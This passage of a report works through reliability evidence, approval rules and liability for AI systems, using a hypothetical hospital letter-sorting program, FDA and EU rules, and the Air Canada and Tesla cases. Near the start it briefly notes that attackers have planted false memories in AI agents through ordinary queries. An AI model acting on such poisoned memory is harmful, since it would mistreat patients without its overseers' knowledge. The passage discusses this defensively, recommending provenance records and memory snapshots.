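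An automatic check can stop some bad updates. A limit of 17 misses on the 1,000 saved letters would block over 90% of updates that double the miss rate. But the program must never learn from those letters, and the hospital has to keep them up to date.

An agent can change its behaviour even if its parameters are frozen, because it may store notes from earlier tasks. For example, it might note that one practice tends to exaggerate and give that practice's patients later appointments. A test that starts with an empty memory wouldn't reveal this, so the assessor should also test a copy of the agent with the notes it has built up in use. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted false memories using only ordinary queries. They recommend recording where each stored item came from and whether its effects can be reversed. The hospital should also keep dated copies of the memory,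 because restoring an old model doesn't remove a bad note.

### Change control plans in the United States

The US FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A significant change normally needs a new application. In 2024, the FDA took a median of 162 days to authorize an AI device, according to Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. At that pace, a developer could make only about two such changes a year.

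Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and needs no further approval for changes that follow it. Under the FDA's current guidance, dated August 2025, a plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The 2024 version listed the same three parts.

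If the referral program were such a device, its plan might allow the developer to retrain it every six months on new letters from family doctors. Each version would have to miss no more than 17 of 1,000 letters that the developer had never seen, and do at least as well as the old version on handwritten ones. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should record any failure to meet such criteria and not release the change, unless the cause lies outside the plan. A plan must keep the device within its intended use, so the developer couldn't use this one to turn the program into a diagnostic tool.

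The makers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, have retrained it under a plan like this. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also excluded test patients from the training data and compared subgroup results with those of the previous version.

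Few manufacturers use these plans, although estimates vary. A study reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Almarie and colleagues found them for 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 22 more in radiology in 2025. The last two counts total 50, more than the 43 that the first study found over three years, so the studies must have counted differently. One possible reason is that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans. The radiology review also found that no public summary stated how much drift would trigger retraining.

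There is no clear public example of an approved device that learns without a person releasing each update. Afdideh and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI devices on the market are "generally locked" after authorization, which allows for exceptions. The rules don't forbid such a device. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set limits on those updates. The engineering company StarFish Medical reports that the 2025 version still covers automatic updates. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

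Generative AI makes advance approval harder because a developer may use one language model to judge changes to another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that a 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests retesting modified devices on benchmarks but doesn't specify the evidence needed for a change selected by a language model. The article proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change.

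### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning in use doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as when a system trains on its own errors.

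*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't say how detailed the description of planned changes must be. A developer therefore can't be sure whether "retraining on new letters" is enough, or whether the description must also limit how far the miss rate may change. Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on changes. Afdideh and colleagues say that no EU law yet offers a full equivalent of the American plans.

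A proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation would introduce plans for future changes to a system. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that these plans cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and that foreseeing changes is often difficult for new kinds of AI. It also reports that manufacturers often avoid the cost of a new assessment by selling models that don't change after release, even though shifts in patients and medical practice gradually make such models less accurate.

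## Deciding whether the system is safe enough to use

The hospital's program misses about 1.2% of urgent letters, but no test can show whether that is acceptable. The hospital must first decide how much harm it will tolerate, then work out which miss rate keeps harm below that level.

### From tolerable harm to a required level

The best-known derivation of an acceptable failure rate comes from civil aviation. European guidance on certifying large aircraft, AMC 25.1309, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flying hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. For new designs to do no worse, all their systems together may cause at most one such accident per ten million hours. The guidance then assumes that about 100 different failures could each be catastrophic, a number it acknowledges is arbitrary. Dividing the allowance equally among them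 gives each failure a limit of one occurrence per billion hours.

At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,500 hours a year, would still have a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years, the figure Littlewood and Strigini give. They consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems. If each aircraft had 100, all only just meeting their limits, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures on average in those 30 years.

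The hospital can do the same sum. The program's 1.2 missed letters a week add up to 62 a year, and the upper limit of 2.1 a week to 109. Many of these patients will ring the hospital or go back to their doctor before the delay does any damage. Suppose one in 20 suffers lasting harm, and the hospital will tolerate at most one such patient a year. With 5,200 urgent letters a year, the highest acceptable miss rate is

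1 / (5,200 × 0.05) ≈ 0.38%

The program alone misses three times as many as the limit allows. But the limit applies to the program and any checks together, so the hospital could also meet it by adding a check that catches at least 68% of the program's misses. Littlewood and Strigini say a computer's reliability requirement should come from an analysis of the larger system, including the chance that each kind of computer failure leads to an accident. Dong and colleagues do this for learned components. They list what could go wrong, then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, to work out how often each part can be allowed to fail. The National Academies describe a component's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of more training data and the cost of handling the component's errors elsewhere in the design.

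The guess that one miss in 20 does lasting harm affects the answer as much as the test does. If the true figure were one in ten, the acceptable miss rate would halve to 0.19%. The hospital can improve the guess only by following up patients whose letters are known to have been missed.

### Three standards for what is tolerable

The hospital chose a limit of one harmed patient a year, and a different hospital might choose another. Regulators have several ways of making this choice, which can give different answers for a system that fails less often than people but on different cases. Suppose staff sorted the same 1,000 urgent letters and missed 30, and the program caught 28 of those but missed 10 that staff caught.

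Civil aviation uses a fixed numerical limit. The hospital's limit is 0.38%, and the program exceeds it whichever letters it misses. The staff exceed it by more, so rejecting the program would leave patients with the worse of the two. A fixed limit makes most sense when people can realistically do without the system, and even then they set it with the alternatives in mind. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the simple designs that fail least also give less protection against an enemy.

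British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also sets an upper limit on risk, and has suggested that a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year is intolerable for members of the public.

Under this principle, the hospital would clearly have to let a nurse read the ten most doubtful letters each week, which takes minutes and catches about 9 of every 12 misses. Reading the rest of the routine pile would take about 15 hours a week, at a minute a letter. If the 3 remaining misses include the 2 that staff also overlook, this extra reading would find only one more miss per 1,000 urgent letters. That is about 5 letters a year, which would spare one patient from harm every four years, or one for every 3,000 hours of reading.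 Whether that is grossly disproportionate is a matter of judgement, and the nurse might prevent more harm by doing something else. The principle does at least make use of a second reader, who helps because people and programs fail on different letters.

The third standard is to do at least as well as a competent human. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Dong and colleagues propose a similar test for learned components, which should be "globally at least equivalent" to human performance or to a system without AI. This standard can be easy to meet where people often fail. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk and operate where a surgeon can't.

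With 12 misses against the staff's 30, the program passes this test overall. It would fail a stricter version that forbade any miss a competent person would have avoided, but so would almost every learned system. The hospital should compare harm as well as misses, because the program could miss fewer letters and still harm more patients. Suppose the 10 letters that only the program missed are mostly faint scans describing dangerous conditions, and one in five of those misses does lasting harm, compared with one in 50 of the 28 that only the staff missed. The program's 10 misses would then harm two patients, and the staff's 28 about 0.6. The hospital should also check who is harmed. If all 10 letters came from one practice with an old scanner, that practice's patients would be worse off even if patients in general were better off. Staff could go on sorting that practice's letters.

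Comparing the system with staff seems the best place for the hospital to start, because staff would have to sort the letters if the system didn't. The hospital can then decide which checks to add by asking which are reasonably practicable.

### The estimate or its upper limit

With the nurse's help, the miss rate falls to about 0.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.9%. At 0.3%, about 0.8 patients a year would be harmed, which is within the hospital's limit, but at the upper end of the interval the figure would be 2.3.

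The argument for using the estimate is that harm rises in proportion to the miss rate, so the expected number of harmed patients depends on the average of the plausible rates, not the worst. But this average can be higher than the observed rate. If every miss rate was equally likely before the test, 3 misses in 1,000 give an average of 0.4%, which is just over the limit.

One reason to use the upper limit is that it encourages developers to run larger tests. A program that misses 3% of urgent letters has a 22% chance of missing none in a test of 50. Its estimated miss rate would then be zero, and a hospital that looked only at the estimate would accept it. The 95% upper limit would be 5.8%, so if the hospital required a lower upper limit, the developer would have to test the program on more letters.

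The two rules can also lead to mistakes that harm different people. If the hospital accepts a program that is worse than it looked, patients whose letters the program misses are harmed, while the developer and the hospital may still save money. If the hospital rejects a good program, the harm falls on patients whose letters staff miss, and probably nobody will ever know that the program would have caught those letters.

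The harm from delay can be large. Suppose the true miss rate with the nurse's help is 0.3%. To have an even chance of getting the 95% upper limit below 0.38%, the hospital would need about 15,000 urgent letters, or nearly three years' supply. If staff kept sorting the post in the meantime, they would miss about 450 of those letters, compared with 45 for the program and nurse. If one in 20 missed letters leads to lasting harm, the delay would do lasting harm to about 20 patients.

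An upper limit is a better rule where waiting does little harm or a failure would be catastrophic, as with a new aircraft that nobody urgently needs. The hospital does not have to choose between rules if it compares the program with its staff, because even the upper end of the range for the program and nurse (0.9%) is well below the lower end for staff (2.0%).

### The integrity levels of IEC 61508

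IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates. If the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once a year, and the plant's owners will tolerate one explosion every 5,000 years, the shutdown system can fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

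| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Demands without failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300 |

The last column, taken from an annex that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives the number of demands needed to show the strictest rate in each range. The annex is only advisory, and for most software the standard relies on development techniques that become more rigorous at each level.

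That is one reason the levels are poorly suited to learned components. Many of the techniques concern designing and checking code, so they are hard to apply to trained networks for the same reason as DO-178C. The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence as a way to correct faults, but advises against it at SIL 2 and above.

The permitted failure rates are another problem. The referral program receives 100 urgent letters a week and misses 1.2% of them, so it fails 1.2 times in 168 hours, or about 0.007 times an hour. That is about 700 times the highest hourly rate allowed for SIL 1. A 1.2% miss rate would fall within SIL 1 in the first column of rates, but that column is for functions that act no more than about once a year. The National Academies find that learned components in general have significant error rates, because their sensors don't capture everything and their methods are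 statistical.

A single integrity level also suggests that a component is about equally dependable throughout its permitted use. The National Academies say that current learned components can't guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. The program that found far fewer people in fog than in daylight is an example. Designers therefore often give the demanding integrity level to a simple monitor or backup, and claim much less dependability for the network.

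The standards also differ on whether software has a failure rate. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, while DO-178C states that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor agree with DO-178C. They point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives a million hours of experience, but doesn't show that any copy will run for two hours. This objection is serious for an agent that builds up a memory, but weak for the referral program.

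### Making a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers of learned systems increasingly use safety cases because they can combine test results with other kinds of evidence. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which requires evidence and reasoning for each safety claim. The core of the hospital's case might look like this:

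| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer patients will suffer lasting harm if the program sorts the letters and a nurse reads the ten most doubtful ones each week than if staff go on sorting them all. |
| Evidence | On the same 1,000 urgent letters, the program and nurse missed 3 (interval 0.06% to 0.9%) and staff missed 30 (2.0% to 4.3%). |
| Assumption | The letters that the program and nurse miss are not much more dangerous than those that staff miss. |
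| Doubt | Three misses are too few to check that assumption, and few of the test letters used the new template. |

The hospital can work out how wrong the assumption would have to be for the claim to fail. Using the estimated miss rates, misses by the program and nurse would have to be at least ten times as likely to do harm as misses by the staff. If each miss rate is at the less favourable end of its interval, slightly more than twice as likely would be enough. The hospital could therefore have staff keep reading all letters in the new template for six months and have doctors judge how dangerous each miss was. Dong and colleagues likewise suggest monitoring the main quantities in a safety case after release and updating the argument.

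Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is the standard example. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after a safety case had failed to deal with the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

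Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but shortening them and renaming them "risk cases". Defenders of safety cases say that a good one states its doubts openly, and that an independent reviewer should try to refute it. This reply seems right but incomplete. A written assumption is easier to attack than an unwritten one, and test reports without an argument can also reflect their writers' hopes. But a list of doubts helps little if the people who write the safety case also choose which doubts to include. The hospital could ask a doctor who had no part in buying the program to argue that it will seriously harm someone within six months, and require an answer before the program goes into use.

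### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires developers to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups, and must resist attempts to manipulate them or their training data.

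The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't require a margin of error. The developer of the referral program could state that it catches 98.8% of urgent letters without mentioning that this figure is based on 12 misses. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions. Leaving out a number is defensible because the law covers systems with very different dangers, but it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to standards and regulators.

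These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The 2028 date applies to the referral program if it is a medical device that needs outside approval. Emergency triage systems are listed in Annex III, so the 2027 date applies to them.

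Under the regulation's grace period, a developer that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date may generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, until its design changes significantly. This condition could discourage developers from improving older systems. The regulation's explanation of the rule doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant change.

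A developer that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only the one on quality management had been published and the rest were still in development. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, as not specific to any sector. The standard is therefore unlikely to set a limit on how many urgent letters a hospital program may miss.

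To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation is positive. The committee will then address any comments in the next version of the standard, so the first may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

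### Road vehicles

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. Carmakers can instead use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. For example, a camera system might fail to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing.

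Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for a vehicle's AI components from the dangers to the whole vehicle. They then specify the training and test data, gather evidence that the components meet the requirements, and set out an argument much like a safety case. They also monitor the system once it is on the road. The specification is voluntary and sets no general limit on error rates, so a carmaker still has to work out how often its cameras may miss a pedestrian.

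## How reliability evidence counts when harm leads to a claim

Suppose a family doctor writes to the hospital about a patient with signs of cancer, and the program marks the letter as routine. By the time a specialist sees the patient, the disease has spread, and the patient asks for compensation. The hospital's safety case doesn't settle this claim, because the safety case concerns all 5,200 urgent letters a year and the court has to decide about one letter.

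The patient can bring two main kinds of claim. In a fault claim, the patient must prove that somebody, such as the hospital or the developer, failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The court looks at what the hospital did to find out the program's miss rate and how it responded. In a product defect claim, the patient must prove that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court looks at the program itself, so a miss rate that is too high can count against even a careful developer.

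### Fault without an error rate

The best-known fault case about a chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved no error rate. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. It rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers.

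Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure accuracy, apparently because the chatbot gave a wrong answer and the airline gave no good explanation for it. Test records might have helped the airline argue that it had been careful, for example if they showed that the chatbot had answered 9,990 of 10,000 questions about fares correctly. It might still have lost, since a refund policy is easy to check. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

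### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The original text covered products released "after" 9 December and the old rules covered those released before it, so neither covered products released on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 extended the new rules to that day.

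The old rules still apply to earlier products, including the hospital's current program. But a substantial modification counts as a new release, even if it comes from an update or the system's own learning. A major retraining in 2027 could therefore bring the program under the new rules.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. Information is not a product, and free open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially. A company that builds free open-source software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. A hospital that develops a program for its own use counts as the program's manufacturer.

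People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss, so Moffatt could not have used these rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, stating that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

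A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings can't make a defective product safe, so the developer of the referral program can't escape liability just by printing "misses 1.2% of urgent letters" in the instructions. The existence of a better product isn't enough to prove a defect.

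None of this sets a maximum miss rate, so the parties will argue about the right comparison. In 2018, the High Court in London rejected claims over metal hip joints, under the 1985 rules, because the claimants had not proved that the joints failed significantly more often than other kinds. By that reasoning, a program that misses fewer letters than staff would be hard to call defective. But the patient could reply that the public expects a program to recognise a plain description of cancer every time, whatever its average miss rate. The patient could also cite the miss rate for a particular kind of letter, such as the 9.4% for poor scans in the new template in the stress test.

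A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this reasoning in 2015 for pacemakers and defibrillators from series with an abnormally high risk of failure. It seems to suit software well, since every copy of a version is identical.

### Help with proof

The patient normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. According to the text that the Council of the EU published, this includes documents that the developer has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. The court must also presume some things in the patient's favour, unless the developer disproves them:

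| What the patient can point to | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It withheld its test results on poor scans |
| The program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | It kept no logs although the law required them |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect | It marked every letter routine for a day |
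| The program is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | It misreads faint scans, and it marked the patient's faint scan routine |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain the mark, but tests show many misses on similar letters |

The last presumption matters most for learned programs. The directive's introduction gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and adds that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. The directive doesn't define "likely", but its introduction contrasts the term with national standards that often require a high degree of probability. It is unclear how much this lowers the standard of proof in countries where claimants already need only show that something is more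 likely than not.

### Updates and undiscoverable defects

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. That defence is much weaker for software, because the directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can supply updates. The defence fails if the defect comes from software under that control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update in June doubles the program's miss rate, the developer can't rely on the good test results of the version it sold in January.

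The directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, and the developer isn't liable if the hospital doesn't install an update that would have prevented the harm. If the hospital substantially retrains the program without the developer's consent and puts it back into service, the hospital counts as the manufacturer.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the developer knew. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

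The defence wouldn't cover the program's trouble with poor scans, which anyone could discover with a printer and a scanner. A weakness that shows up once in a million letters is a harder case. The developer could argue that no practical test would have found it, and the patient could reply that engineers know learned programs have hidden weaknesses, even if they can't find each one. In 2001, an English judge accepted a similar argument in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C, because the producers knew of the risk although they could not yet identify the infected bags.

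### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A patient who says that the hospital used the program carelessly has to rely on national fault law, not the product rules. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

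*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the European Parliament divided over the issue in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a new act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. However, that Act doesn't create a general right to compensation.

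*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate, including over harm during testing. Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses a gap in the rules on such harm, because a developer can escape the product rules by proving that it had neither placed the system on the market nor put it into service.

### Tesla in the American courts

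The most important recent American case involves a driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, which struck two people nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the Tesla had detected the stop sign, the parked car and a pedestrian, but didn't sound an alarm or use its emergency brakes.

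Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that one alleged defect was that drivers could switch on Autopilot outside its operational design domain, on roads it could not handle. In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages.

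In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. In July, while the appeal was still pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site 快科技 (2026).

Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) summarises an order that admitted 211 reports of other crashes only to show that Tesla had notice of a possible danger. The court allowed more detail about three other crashes. A court admits evidence of other accidents if they are similar enough to the one in dispute, while someone assessing reliability wants data on all accidents and the miles driven. Without the mileage, the 211 reports do not give a failure rate, but they are still good evidence that Tesla had reason to investigate.

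Causation was also difficult. The plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would not have picked up his phone without Autopilot. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Bloom still let the case proceed because there was enough evidence that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible.

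Other claimants have failed for lack of technical evidence. Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026) describes a driver who blamed a faulty touchscreen for a crash but called no expert. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claim, holding that proving a defect in complex software requires expert testimony. The European presumption for complex cases might have helped this driver, but only if there had been some evidence that a defect was likely.

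Another Florida case also involved test records, but it concerned a Tesla's suspension rather than its software. Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit* reports that Tesla's lawyers said they could find no reports of incidents during testing, although the company had thousands of pages of them. In October 2025, the judge ordered Tesla to pay the families' legal costs for the violations and warned of harsher penalties. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that, in what appears to be the same case, a family has asked the court to impose case-ending sanctions over records of underbody impact tests.

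### What a miss rate proves about one patient

Staff missed 30 of the hospital's 1,000 test letters, or 3%. Suppose the court cautiously accepts only the lower end of the interval, 2%, as the staff's miss rate. The program misses 1.2%. The hospital argues that the program can't have harmed the patient, because it misses fewer urgent letters than staff do.

This argument confuses two questions. General causation is about whether something can cause a certain kind of harm, and how it changes the risk across many people. Individual causation is about whether it caused this person's harm. The miss rates show that using the program prevents about 8 misses in every 1,000 urgent letters. They don't show whether staff would have caught this patient's letter, because that depends on how many letters both would miss:

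| Letters in 1,000 that both miss | Program's 12 misses that staff would catch | Chance that staff would have caught this letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 83% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 12 | 0 | 0% |

Every row is compatible with miss rates of 1.2% for the program and 2% for staff. To choose between the rows, the court needs a test in which the program and staff read the same letters. In the hospital's test, staff caught 10 of the 12 letters that the program missed, which suggests an 83% chance that they would have caught the patient's letter. The exact 95% interval runs from 52% to 98%, so the patient can probably show that staff would have caught it, even though the program is better overall.

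A formula from cases about drugs and chemicals would give the wrong answer here. If a disease affects 3 in 1,000 exposed workers and 1 in 1,000 others, the chance that exposure caused an exposed worker's disease is

1 − 1/*R*

where *R* is the ratio of the two risks. With *R* = 3, this is 67%. For the program, *R* is 1.2/2 = 0.6, and the formula gives −67%, which is meaningless. It assumes that exposure never protects anyone, but the program protects some patients and harms others.

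The right comparison also depends on what the patient says went wrong. The hospital was hardly careless in choosing the program over staff, so proving that staff would have caught the letter may not establish fault. The patient could instead argue that the hospital should have had a nurse read the ten most doubtful letters each week, which would have caught about 9 of the 12 misses. In a defect claim, the comparison is with a program without the defect. If the alleged defect is a weakness on faint scans, the patient has to show that a clearer scan, or a program without that weakness, would have led to a different mark.

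Evidence about the letter itself is better than any of these averages. If the program logged a 3% probability that the letter was urgent, the letter was probably doubtful enough for the nurse to have read it. The hospital could mix the letter in with others and give them all to 20 staff who don't know about the claim. If 19 mark it urgent, staff would very probably have caught it. An expert could also run the same version of the program on a clean copy, if the hospital has kept that version.

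The patient must then show that the delay caused the harm. Suppose 75 in 100 such patients recover with prompt treatment, but only 40 in 100 recover after a delay. If delay never helps, 35 of the 60 who don't recover after a delay (58%) would have recovered with prompt treatment. Multiplying this by the 83% chance that staff would have caught the letter gives 49%. A court could therefore find for the patient if it decides each step separately, but not if it combines the two probabilities.

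Requiring a claim to be more likely than not also produces odd results across many patients. If staff would have caught 10 of the 12 letters, all 12 patients could win by relying on that average, including the two whose letters staff would have missed too. If staff would have caught only 5, all 12 could lose. Paying each patient in proportion to the probability that staff would have caught their letter would make the total about right, but some patients would get too little and others too much. Proportional payment seems a reasonable last resort when there is no evidence about individual letters.

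An insurer can set a premium without solving this problem because it only needs to know how many claims to expect. If one in 20 missed letters harms a patient, as guessed earlier, the hospital's 62 missed letters a year would harm about three patients. If half of them won claims averaging €200,000, the expected cost would be about €310,000 a year. If the miss rate were at the upper end of its interval, the expected cost would be about €550,000. With the nurse's check, the estimate falls to about €80,000. A careful insurer would charge for the uncertainty as well as the expected cost, so a larger test could lower the premium by reducing that uncertainty.

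### Whether measuring failures is a legal risk

A developer's lawyer might advise against testing the program on poor scans. A test that shows a high miss rate creates a document that the patient can use to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

The Benavides case gives this argument some support. Tesla's records showed that in three months McGee had set off 23 "strikeouts", which penalise inattentive driving. He often responded by parking briefly and then switching Autopilot back on. The plaintiffs used the records to argue that Tesla knew about this misuse and did little to stop it, which would have been harder to argue without them. Before the trial, Bloom ruled that a jury could find "reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025), which made punitive damages possible.

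Failing to measure a system's reliability can itself be careless. A hospital that relies on a program without knowing how many urgent letters it misses has not taken reasonable care. Air Canada lost its chatbot case even though no one had measured the chatbot's errors. Ignorance is an even weaker defence in a European defect claim, because the court considers which defects someone could have discovered, not which ones the developer knew about.

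I think the reply is mostly right, but the European rules leave some incentive not to test. Developers have to disclose only the evidence they have, so a court can presume a defect if a developer hides a test report, but not merely because it never ran the test. A patient would then have to pay an expert to test the program, which few could afford. Laws that require particular tests would reduce this incentive, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can also lead to a presumption of defect.

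The strongest evidence against a company is a test that found a danger the company then ignored. If a hospital's test finds a problem with poor scans and the hospital sends letters warning its staff, the test becomes evidence of care. Testing is therefore much less risky for a company willing to act on the results.

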